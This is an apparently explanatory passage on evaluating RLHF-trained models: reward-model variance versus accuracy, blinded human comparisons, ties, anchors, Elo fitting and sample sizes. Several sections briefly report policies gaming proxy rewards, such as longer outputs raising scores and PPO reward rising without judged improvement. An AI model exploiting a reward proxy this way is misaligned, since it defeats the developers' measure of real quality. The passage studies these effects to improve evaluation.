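Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good, a middling or a poor answer. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. The initial push towards the good answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average, which is only 1/3 × 0.02, or about 0.007. Another reward model scores the answers 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, which wrongly puts the poor answer above the middling one, but its push towards the good answer is 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.167. Training therefore starts 25 times faster with the less accurate reward model.

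Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the outputs a policy is likely to produce. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for the true reward as well as the proxy.

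Multiplying every score by ten would also increase the variance, so for their experiments the team first put all the reward models on a common scale. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of outputs, some from the starting policy and some from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by taking the gold reward and shrinking the gaps between scores without changing the order. Here are three of the six, with the gold reward for comparison:

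| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, improvement in the gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's outputs. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94.

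The negative figure doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because the sixth reward model was artificial and, as Razin and colleagues point out, the relationship changes with the reward models under study. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because inaccurate reward models are more prone to over-optimisation. Still, their result may explain why moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024).

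Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely outputs and nearly identical scores to another's, so no single leaderboard can identify the best reward model for every policy. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models, whose ranking changed with the starting policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance with every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise with it.

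### Some errors do more damage than others

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but Shang and colleagues showed that some mistakes are harmless and a few help. Training changes an output's probability in proportion to its current probability, so a common, mediocre output can become more likely faster than a rare, excellent one. In one simulation, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. With correct scores, the policy settled on the mediocre output and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored that output at −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

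They used this idea to design a fairer accuracy measure. It doesn't count a mistake if all the worse outputs in the test score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make those outputs more common. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

Razin's and Shang's teams both used a reward model called ArmoRM as their main gold model, but it's a rough stand-in for human preference. ArmoRM was one of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues tested with members of the public, and the policy trained with it scored only 11 Elo points above its starting model, equivalent to a 52% win rate. However, Razin's and Shang's teams both saw similar results with a different gold model.

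Lai and colleagues give the clearest example of a reward model test failing to predict how well the trained policy performs. They compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same policy, and reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of conversation, science, coding and instruction following, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

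The difference showed up in the reasons the reward models gave. In one example, the message comes from someone upset about a failed presentation. The better answer is kinder, but a reward model may choose it because it has bullet points. A benchmark would count that choice as correct, but in training the model would be rewarding bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

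Counting a reward model's choice as correct only if its reasoning was also sound raised the correlation with policy quality to between 0.92 and 0.96. This is promising, but it comes from a handful of reward models, including some that the team had trained to reason soundly. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

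### Outputs that exist only after training

Testers can only check a reward model on outputs that already exist. Training then produces new outputs, partly shaped by the reward model's errors. Since reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar outputs, a good test result on the old outputs may not hold for the new ones.

Testing the reward model on outputs from the starting policy helps at first. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), reward models trained on other models' outputs improved on held-out examples of the same kind but didn't improve the policy. But a test built from the starting policy's outputs becomes dated as the policy changes, and Wen and colleagues found that such tests did not consistently predict results better. Some problems also appear only during training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise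 scores by making outputs longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable.

A reward can stay reliable throughout a training run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that was adjusted on answers from four other models, then frozen while a new policy trained against it. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The researchers could check this because they had an answer key for all 25,600 of the policy's answers.

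Testing reward models beforehand can rule out poor ones, which leaves fewer policies to train and compare, and Malik and colleagues call a good benchmark score a prerequisite for successful RLHF. But a task like writing a polite email to a landlord has no answer key. To check whether the reward model is still right about the emails the trained policy writes, someone has to read them and say which are better, which is already most of the work of comparing versions.

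## How is a head-to-head comparison of versions run?

In the landlord example, comparing two versions on 200 prompts means collecting 400 emails and 200 verdicts. Setting up the comparisons takes more work than reading the emails, because many things besides quality can affect which email a person picks.

### Prompts and sampling settings

The comparison should use prompts that neither version was trained on, since a version may do unusually well on prompts from its training. The prompts should also differ from those the team used to pick the checkpoint, or the result will partly reflect the checkpoint's luck on those prompts. Stiennon and colleagues set aside 1,913 Reddit posts for choosing between models during development and left them out of their final evaluations.

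Prompts should resemble what users will ask, or the ranking may not hold for their questions. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let people write their own prompts. Ten AI agents had each fine-tuned the same base model, and visitors at a conference and online put questions to two of the resulting models at a time. This is more realistic than using a fixed list of prompts, but less controlled. Each pair of models answers different questions, so chance can give one model more of the kind it handles well.

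Sampling settings matter because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. The "temperature" sets how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. If two versions run at different temperatures, the comparison measures the settings as well as the training. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of zero for every model because it had produced better summaries than higher temperatures.

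Bai and colleagues stopped using top-p sampling, which rules out unlikely tokens, because their RLHF models gave better replies without it. The Elo scores of their starting models were then closer together than those of similar models in an earlier experiment. They thought the change in sampling was the main reason, though their workers had also changed and grown used to better models.

To find out what training changed, a tester has to give every version the same sampling settings and standing instructions, though these can still suit one version better than another. *RSI Arena* let each agent choose settings for its own model, which makes sense when the question is which finished product people prefer. One agent submitted five versions that differed only in their sampling settings or standing instructions.

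### Hiding which version wrote what

Raters who know which output came from the newer version may expect it to be better and judge accordingly. *DARC* (2026) calls this expectation bias, and its raters saw no model names or technical details. Even without names, the way text appears on screen can reveal which model wrote it. Some of Bai and colleagues' models used best-of-n sampling and couldn't show their text word by word as the others did, so the team displayed both replies only when both were finished.

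Position is another source of error. Suppose people pick the left-hand output 55% of the time when two outputs are equally good. A version that always appears on the left would then win 55% of comparisons without being any better. If a coin toss decides the sides for each pair, each version is equally likely to get the advantage, and the expected win rate is 50%.

Which output is labelled A has to be chosen at random separately for each pair. Otherwise, a rater who liked A in the first few pairs might keep favouring it. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), raters saw outputs labelled only A and B and were told not to assume that A was the same model in every row. *DARC* also shuffled the order of the items for each rater, so that tiredness didn't always affect the same ones. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of how people rate translations, shuffled the documents too and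 let raters go back and change earlier answers.

### Written criteria

Without written criteria, one rater may reward thoroughness and another brevity, so the win rate will depend on who did the rating. In an OpenAI project before its 2020 work on summaries, for example, labellers often gave high ratings to summaries that the company's researchers thought were average, and the trained models reflected those ratings.

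For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, conciseness and matching the post's style. New labellers practised on shared examples, and for some of these they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

Bai and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in 2022. They told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise let them decide what counted as helpful, hoping that a variety of views would make up for lighter checking. Their researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

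The criteria raters use also limit what a win means. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* instructed its raters to judge content rather than presentation. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) asked its raters, "Which demonstrates the stated values better?" A version that wins on that question may be no more useful than its rival.

### Ties

Most comparisons allow ties, because raters forced to choose between two outputs they find equally good would in effect choose at random. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side, as in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026). *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* instead leaves ties out of the win rate and reports their share separately.

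How ties are counted can change the win rate substantially. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of human raters preferred the trained policy to its starting model in 50.7% of comparisons and preferred the starting model in 8.7%. The other 40.6% had no winner. Counting those ties as half a win gives the trained policy a win rate of 71.0%, while leaving them out gives it 85.4%. To interpret a win rate, a reader therefore needs to know both how ties were counted and how common they were.

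Visitors to RSI Arena could also vote that both answers were bad, and 129 of the 1,291 accepted votes were of this kind. These votes count as ties in the ratings, which loses information, because a tie between two useless answers affects a win rate in the same way as a tie between two good ones.

### Checking the raters

One reader per pair is usually enough, but several people should judge some of the pairs so that the tester knows how often they disagree. Stiennon and colleagues gave each labeller 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool. On pairs that enough labellers had seen, taking the majority view of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one verdict per pair, because labelling new pairs yielded more data for the same effort.

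Raters' standards can shift during a long project, which would make later versions look better or worse than they are. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues kept including pairs that compared a supervised model's summaries with human-written ones. Since neither was changing, any steady change in the result would have come from the raters. The result stayed roughly constant.

Careless voting is a bigger problem when anyone can take part. *RSI Arena* counted a vote only if the visitor had enough time to read both answers. It also planted pairs in which one answer was off-topic, and visitors passed 100 of these 102 checks. It accepted 1,291 of 1,685 votes in ordinary first-round comparisons.

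The testers need a check on themselves as well. If they decide what counts as success after seeing the results, they can always find a standard that the new version meets. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, set its rule before any version had answered its 100 sealed prompts. A new version needed a net preference of at least 10 points over each of two rivals, with an uncertainty interval entirely above zero. (A judge model stood in for human readers here.)

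### Choosing the opponent

A developer deciding whether to release a new version can compare it directly with the one it would replace. This shows whether the new version is better than the current one but makes long-term progress hard to track. Each version might narrowly beat the one before it even though the newest is no better than the first, especially if the prompts or raters change between comparisons.

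Versions tested in separate rounds can be compared through a common opponent. After the first round of RSI Arena, each agent received the votes on its model and trained it further. Both rounds included NVIDIA's own fine-tuned version of the base model, so the team compared each model's gap to that version instead of matching the old and new models directly. With scores adjusted for length and formatting, one model went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind. The method assumes that a gap means the same thing in both rounds, although visitors asked different questions.

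Using an anchor also reduces the number of match-ups. With 22 models, comparing the anchor with each of the others takes 21 match-ups, while comparing every model with every other takes 22 × 21 / 2 = 231. With only three versions, comparing all of them takes three match-ups. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* did this for a starting model, a supervised version and a version with further preference training. Each rater judged 150 pairs per match-up, or 450 in total.

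Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used judge models to test 22 models as anchors on 750 prompts. They compared the ranking from each anchor with the ranking from all 231 match-ups. With one judge, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.957 for the best anchor and 0.818 for the worst. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so two-thirds of the comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. Very weak anchors were similarly uninformative because they lost too often. OpenAI's choice of a middling anchor for InstructGPT was therefore a good one.

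Human-written answers can be poor, which weakens their appeal as a baseline for comparing versions. When Stiennon and colleagues tested summaries of news articles, labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to the dataset's reference summaries, so the references were easy to beat. In 20 of the 143 judgements the researchers examined, the reference lost by at least 3 points on a 7-point scale. It omitted a key point in 13 of these and included information that wasn't in the article in 10. The references were probably highlights from news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline.

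### Two versions that both beat the anchor

Even a well-chosen anchor can put two versions in the wrong order. Suppose versions A and B each face an anchor on 100 prompts, and the tester then compares them directly:

| Prompts | Result against the anchor | A preferred to B | B preferred to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Both win | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | Both lose | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | A wins, B loses | 10 | 0 |
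| **100** | **A wins 70, B wins 60** | **40** | **60** |

Version A does better against the anchor, but people prefer version B in a direct match, even though each person's preferences are consistent. The two versions get different results against the anchor on only 10 of the 100 prompts. On the other 90, their results are the same, so comparing them with the anchor doesn't show that B is usually better.

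Raters can also be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found such cycles in a judge model's verdicts on 4.0% of prompts when the three models being compared differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. Versions from one training run are often similar, so comparisons between them may be more prone to cycles.

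Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles after averaging over all the prompts, but the ranking of 20 models still depended on the anchor. Comparing every pair of models directly raised the correlation with a human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. This small gain required many more comparisons, which suggests saving direct comparisons for the versions that matter most.

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) created extra training data for a reward model by generating many outputs for a prompt and pairing the best with the worst, as ranked by an existing preference model. They used several reward models to train policies to summarise Reddit posts, then measured each policy's win rate against the supervised starting model on 1,000 prompts.

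The team then compared three of the best policies directly, again on 1,000 prompts. They had trained one policy's reward model on all the human comparisons. They had trained the other two reward models on half of those comparisons, adding labels from a language model for one and West-of-N pairs for the other. They used GPT-4 as the judge, gave it each pair of responses in both orders, and recorded a draw if its choice changed with the order. The results largely agreed with the earlier win rates, and the West-of-N policy beat both of the others.

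This shows that an anchor can give the right order, at least for three policies on one task. GPT-4 also produced the first-stage win rates, so the agreement doesn't show that people would have ranked the policies the same way.

Direct matches matter most when the leaders are close. At the end of RSI Arena's second round, the order of the top models was unsettled, so the team ran extra matches between three of them. NVIDIA's version beat the model trained by the agent GPT-6 Astra by 39 matches to 18, and the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 17 to 6. The Flash-trained model beat the Astra-trained one by 18 to 10.

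### OpenAI's comparisons with human-written summaries

In Stiennon et al. (2020), labellers first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

The win rates mentioned earlier, 61% for the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy and 43% for the larger supervised model, come from separate comparisons with summaries written by the posts' authors. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, these rates would imply that the RLHF policy beats the supervised model in about 67% of direct comparisons.

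Length complicated the result, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies had learned to write them. The team had limited the problem by using only posts whose human summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's policy always stopped within 48 tokens, which also made the comparison fairer.

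Within that range, Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect of length with a statistical model of this form:

log-odds of winning = advantage of the policy + b × log(length ratio)

When the length ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, so only the policy's advantage at equal length remains. To use invented numbers, if that advantage is 0.62, the coefficient b on the log length ratio is 1.25, and the policy's summaries are 20% longer than the references, the log-odds are 0.62 + 1.25 × 0.18, or about 0.85. That is a win rate of 70%. At equal length, the log-odds are 0.62 and the win rate is 65%. OpenAI reported the same win rates for its larger RLHF policy, with 6.7 billion parameters: 70% before adjusting for length and 65% after. Length explained about a third of that policy's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

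*RSI Arena* used a similar adjustment in 2026 for length, headings, list items and bold text, after longer answers had won 72% of the first round's decisive votes. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's version led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 to 1,161. With it, they were nearly level at 1,094 and 1,095. Reporting both sets of figures is safer, because this kind of adjustment doesn't separate padding from useful detail and may also remove a real advantage.

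Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often people agreed. On pairs of summaries from one supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. On the comparisons behind the 61% and 43% figures, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time when they discussed the pairs, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from hard cases rather than fixed differences in taste.

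### Anthropic's live conversations

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers write their own prompts. A worker opened a conversation with a request, and two models each wrote a reply. The worker chose the better one and wrote the next message, and the same two models replied again. Each choice counted as one win for the model that wrote the preferred reply. The team discarded comparisons where the worker was unsure which reply was better.

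Unlike single prompts, live conversations test whether a model copes with follow-up questions and corrections. They also avoid a weakness of stored conversations, in which other models wrote the earlier turns. The team's reward model gave noticeably different scores on stored and live conversations, which accounted for much of the gap between the progress it predicted and the progress workers saw.

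Because the two models share a conversation, each may be building on the other's replies after the first turn, so a weak model can benefit from a strong one's earlier answer. Several choices by one worker in one conversation are also weaker evidence than the same number from separate conversations.

### How recent reports describe their comparisons

Small research projects now often publish their raters' instructions, while large developers may give much less detail. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes its human evaluation in a few sentences. Raters on Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, compared two Gemma 4 models with other leading models in blind, side-by-side tests, and the report gives the results as Elo scores. These scores rank the finished models against their competitors, but measuring how much any one stage of training contributed would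 require a comparison with the version from before that stage.

### Why people compare instead of giving marks

People use scales differently, so raters need practice before they give marks. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant first worked through five practice questions with example answers already marked from 1 to 5. Comparing outputs takes less preparation and can reveal small differences, since two emails might both get a 4 even though one is clearly better.

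A win rate doesn't show whether either output is any good, or why people preferred one. To find out, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers score summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Written rules fixed parts of the scale. For example, a summary with any statement that wasn't in the post could score at most 5 for accuracy. The RLHF policies beat the supervised models on all four measures, most clearly on coverage, so labellers seem to have preferred the RLHF summaries largely because they included more of the important information. The larger policy's summaries scored 7 overall 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries.

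Some recent studies collect both scores and head-to-head comparisons. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 pieces of writing on five qualities. The study also included a separate set of 30 comparisons to judge which piece followed its instructions better and which was better written.

In the landlord example, marking each quality separately could explain the 50.5% win rate. The late checkpoint's emails might score higher than the starting model's on completeness but lower on brevity, so that the two effects almost cancel out. The developer would then know to train for shorter emails that keep the useful detail.

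## How do wins and losses become a score, and how many are needed?

Comparing two versions gives one win rate, which a developer can read as it stands. Comparing seven versions with one another gives 21 win rates, and few people can look at a grid of 21 percentages and see whether training is making progress. Developers therefore often reduce the results to one Elo score per version. The difference between two Elo scores predicts a win rate:

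P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Here E_A and E_B are the two versions' scores. Equal scores predict 50%, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

This is the Bradley–Terry formula that converts reward scores into probabilities, written with powers of 10 instead of e. A 1-point lead in reward-model score equals a lead of 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points and predicts a 73% win rate. Bai and colleagues used this conversion in 2022 to plot their reward model's predicted progress on the same chart as the progress crowdworkers saw. In the landlord example, the reward model's 1-point lead predicts a lead of 174 Elo points. With ties split, the verdicts on the 200 prompts came to 101 wins and 99 losses, a lead of 3.5 Elo points.

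The conversion works only where the reward model's predicted win probabilities are accurate. Bai and colleagues checked this on held-out comparisons. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that outputs they gave a 73% chance of winning won about 73% of the time. Those also trained on harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

### Fitting all the results at once

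To find the scores, Bai and colleagues looked for the ones that make the observed results most probable. If workers preferred version A N_A times and version B N_B times, the log-likelihood of those counts is:

log P = −N_A log(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)) − N_B log(1 + exp(r_A − r_B))

Each r is an Elo score divided by 174. This is the loss used to train a reward model with the sign flipped, except that each version has a single score, whereas a reward model scores each output separately.

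Suppose A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 80. Equal scores give a log-likelihood of −138.6. A 174-point lead for A gives −142.7, which is worse, because it makes B's 80 wins too surprising. The best value is −134.6, at a lead of 70 points, where the predicted win rate is exactly the observed 60%. For two versions there is a shortcut:

lead = 400 × log10(N_A / N_B)

With more versions, a program adds up the log-likelihoods of all the pairs and searches for the scores that maximise the total. With those scores, each version's predicted number of wins over all its matches equals the number it actually won, though its predicted result in any single match can still differ from the actual one.

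As with reward scores, the zero point is arbitrary. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets one model's score to zero and shows that, with enough data, the likelihood then has at most one peak. A version that wins every match has no finite best score, because a larger lead always fits a perfect record better.

### Updating after each match

Chess ratings traditionally work differently. Both players' scores change after every game:

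new E_A = E_A + K × (S − P)

S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. P is the win probability calculated from the old scores, and K sets how much the scores change. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) describes K as an arbitrary constant that people usually set by hand.

Updating scores after each match suits chess, where players improve and decline and recent games should count for more. A saved checkpoint never changes, so its first match is as informative as its last. Liu and colleagues show that each update is a small step, based on a single match, towards the peak of the same likelihood. Later steps partly undo earlier ones, so the order of matches affects the final scores.

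Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32, A wins the first ten matches and B wins the next ten. They have won equally often, but A finishes about 130 points behind. With K at 1, A finishes only 0.3 points behind, but a small K makes ratings adjust slowly. After 200 matches with K at 1, a version with a true lead of 75 points would typically show less than half of it.

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of match order by simulating 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffling the results. When one model had a 60% chance of winning each match, its rating stayed clearly ahead. At 51%, the ratings kept crossing, and a high K made this worse. Similarly, with human votes, a model that won 64% of its matches kept its lead at every setting, while two models that had split their matches 51–49 could swap places when the order changed.

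One recommendation is to average the scores over at least 100 random orderings of the matches. This removes the effect of match order, but reshuffling the results adds no new evidence. Two equally good models could easily produce a 51% win rate over 1,000 matches by chance, even if the average score is stable.

Boubdir and colleagues also found that the ranking of three models could be wrong. In one simulation, A usually beat B, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never played C. With K at 1, C's score was 19 points above B's, even after averaging over 100 orderings of the games. B had lost points to A, and the small updates lowered C's score too slowly to put it below B's. With K at 16, the ranking was correct. The simulated models were perfectly consistent, so the updating caused the error.

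Fitting all the results at once removes the need to choose K and makes the order of matches irrelevant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it whenever the full record is available. The choice of method can change a ranking. Liu and colleagues rated 20 models on 4,321 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Two of the models, Koala-13B and Vicuna-7B, had roughly even results against each other. Updating the ratings after each match ranked Koala above Vicuna, which they attribute to Koala's many wins over weak models. The joint fit ranked Vicuna higher because it had lost less often to other models.

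Liu and colleagues also gave each rater a reliability score, estimated together with the models' scores. When they deliberately corrupted some raters' votes, nearly all of those raters got scores below zero. But the method measures agreement with the other raters, so a careful rater with unusual tastes would also score badly.

### A tournament between seven versions

Dai and colleagues ran a tournament in 2025 that shows the whole calculation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which agreed with 83% of held-out preferences, and used it to train policies with three methods: ordinary PPO; worst-case optimisation (WCO), which uses the lowest score from several reward models; and BSPO, their own method, which penalises unsupported tokens.

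Each of the three training methods produced checkpoints at 79 and 158 steps, which made seven versions including the starting model. GPT-4o, standing in for human raters, judged every pair of versions on a set of test prompts. The proxy reward rose throughout training with all three methods.

| Version | Win rate against the starting model | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | n/a | 1178 |
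| PPO, step 79 | 50.8% | 1182 |
| PPO, step 158 | 46.8% | 1164 |
| WCO, step 79 | 53.2% | 1202 |
| WCO, step 158 | 51.8% | 1195 |
| BSPO, step 79 | 57.5% | 1225 |
| BSPO, step 158 | 61.5% | 1254 |

The scores average 1200 by convention. Dai and colleagues give the formula for updating scores after each match, with win rates in place of single results, but the published scores agree with fitting all the scores at once. For example, the starting model's six win rates add up to 2.78, as do the six win rates predicted from the Elo scores.

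The last BSPO checkpoint beat the starting model 61.5% of the time. That result alone implies a lead of 400 × log10(0.615/0.385), or 81 points. The fitted Elo scores give a lead of 75 points, which predicts a win rate of 60.7%. The two leads differ because the scores are fitted to all 21 results, and the checkpoint did slightly worse against some other versions than an 81-point lead would suggest.

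Dai and colleagues conclude that PPO improved by step 79 and then suffered a "severe decline" by step 158. Whether the win rates support this conclusion depends on how many prompts each one was computed from.

### How far chance can move a win rate

If verdicts are independent, the standard error of a win rate p over n comparisons is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured win rate and the win rate that an unlimited number of prompts would give. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of that value.

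Dai and colleagues don't give the number of prompts in their account of the tournament, but if ties count as half a win, the printed win rates for 15 of the 21 match-ups fit 252 prompts to the last digit. For example, 97 wins out of 252 would appear as 38.49% and 121.5 wins as 48.21%, and both figures are in their results. The other six match-ups don't fit, so 252 is only an estimate.

At that size the standard error is about 3.1 points. PPO's final checkpoint scored 46.8% against the starting model, about one standard error below 50%. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that far from 50% would turn up about a third of the time. The 95% interval runs from about 41% to 53%, so we can't tell from this match whether PPO made the model worse.

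BSPO's 61.5% is more than three and a half standard errors above 50%. Two equal versions would produce a result this lopsided in about one of every 4,000 matches, so it would be unusual even as the most extreme of 21. The interval is still wide, from about 55% to 68%, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 to 130 Elo points.

The final PPO checkpoint lost to all six other versions, and the joint fit uses all of those results. If every comparison were independent, the standard error of a difference between two Elo scores would be about 12 points, compared with 22 from a single match. PPO's fall of 17.6 points between its two checkpoints would then be 1.5 standard errors, which suggests a real decline but doesn't establish one. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the comparisons share answers. One bad answer from the last PPO checkpoint could count as six losses, one against each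 opponent.

The fall would be small even if it were real, since a gap of 17.6 points means the later checkpoint should win 47.5% of comparisons with the earlier one. The better-supported finding is that PPO's reward kept rising while GPT-4o's verdicts provided no evidence that the last checkpoint was better than the starting model.

These intervals account only for chance, and GPT-4o's preferences may also differ from people's. *JudgeArena* (2026) used 2,000 battles between 20 models to compare Elo scores based on a judge model's verdicts with scores based on human votes. With its default judge, the two differed by an average of 54 points per model. Errors may partly cancel between two versions of the same model, but 54 points is large compared with a 75-point lead.

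### How many comparisons are enough?

A tester can work out the number of comparisons in advance. Suppose the true win rate differs from 50% by d, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from an even split to count as significant. The 0.84 adds enough margin for 80% of results to reach that threshold, and 0.25 is p(1 − p) for an even match.

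| True win rate | Elo lead | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 53.2% | 22 | 1,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 |

Detecting a difference as small as PPO's 3.2 points would therefore take about 2,000 comparisons, nearly eight times the 252 that Dai and colleagues seem to have had. With 252, a tester would miss a true decline of that size about five times out of six. Halving the difference quadruples the number of comparisons needed, so successive checkpoints from one run, which differ only slightly, take a great many to tell apart.

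The number of comparisons needed also depends on the question. In the landlord example, the checkpoint won 50.5% of 200 comparisons, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. This result is too uncertain to show whether the checkpoint is slightly better or slightly worse than the starting model. But the reward model predicted 73%, which is more than six standard errors away, so 200 comparisons are plenty to show that its prediction was wrong.

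Lopsided contests need even fewer matches. In RSI Arena's extra matches, NVIDIA's version beat the Astra-trained model 39–18, which is 2.8 standard errors from an even split. The Flash-trained model beat the Astra-trained one 18–10, but that is only 1.5 standard errors from even, so it is still unclear which of the two is better.

### Ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore counts each tie as half a win for both sides. Leaving out undecided comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did, spreads the Elo scores further apart. For example, the trained policy's win rates in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* are 71.0% with ties and 85.4% without them, which convert to leads of 156 and 307 Elo points.

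Counting ties as half a win also makes the win rate less variable, because a half is never far from the average. If t is the share of ties, the standard error becomes:

standard error = √((p(1 − p) − t/4)/n)

In an even match with 40% ties, this standard error is 23% smaller than the simple formula gives. Dai and colleagues don't report their share of ties, so 3.1 points may overstate the uncertainty in their win rates. But nearly three-quarters of the verdicts would have to be ties for PPO's 46.8% to differ significantly from 50%.

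### Several verdicts on one prompt

Asking five people about each of 200 prompts produces 1,000 verdicts, but they carry less information than one verdict on each of 1,000 prompts. If one email is plainly better, all five people will probably pick it, and the last four verdicts add little. The effective number of comparisons is:

total verdicts / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of verdicts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same prompt. With m = 5 and an invented ρ of 0.4, the 1,000 verdicts give about as much information as 385 independent ones. The standard error is then 2.5 points, but a tester who treated all the verdicts as independent would report 1.6.

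The simplest remedy is to average the verdicts on each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. For Elo scores, testers often use the bootstrap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes drawing a new set of matches at random from the old ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every score. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of a version's scores form its interval. When prompts have several verdicts, or several versions answer the same prompts, the tester should draw whole prompts instead of single matches. Otherwise the interval will usually be too narrow.

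### Cycles

Elo gives each version a single number, so it can't represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. Each version wins half its matches, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More data would make the scores more precise, but the predictions would still be wrong.

Cycles that are easy to miss in a list of Elo scores are easy to find in the win rates. Xu and colleagues found cycles in a judge model's verdicts, and these were strongly linked to the judge's sensitivity to the order of the two outputs. A tester can compare each measured win rate with the rate predicted from the Elo scores. Dai and colleagues' tournament had no cycles, and every measured rate was within about 2 percentage points of its prediction. That gap is less than one standard error, so a single scale describes these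 seven versions well.

Bai and colleagues point out that if A leads B by 2 units of reward and B leads C by 2, A's real lead over C will probably be less than 4 units, which would equal nearly 700 Elo points and a predicted win rate of 98%. Adding up the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints may therefore exaggerate total progress over a long training run. Comparing the first and last checkpoints directly is a useful check.

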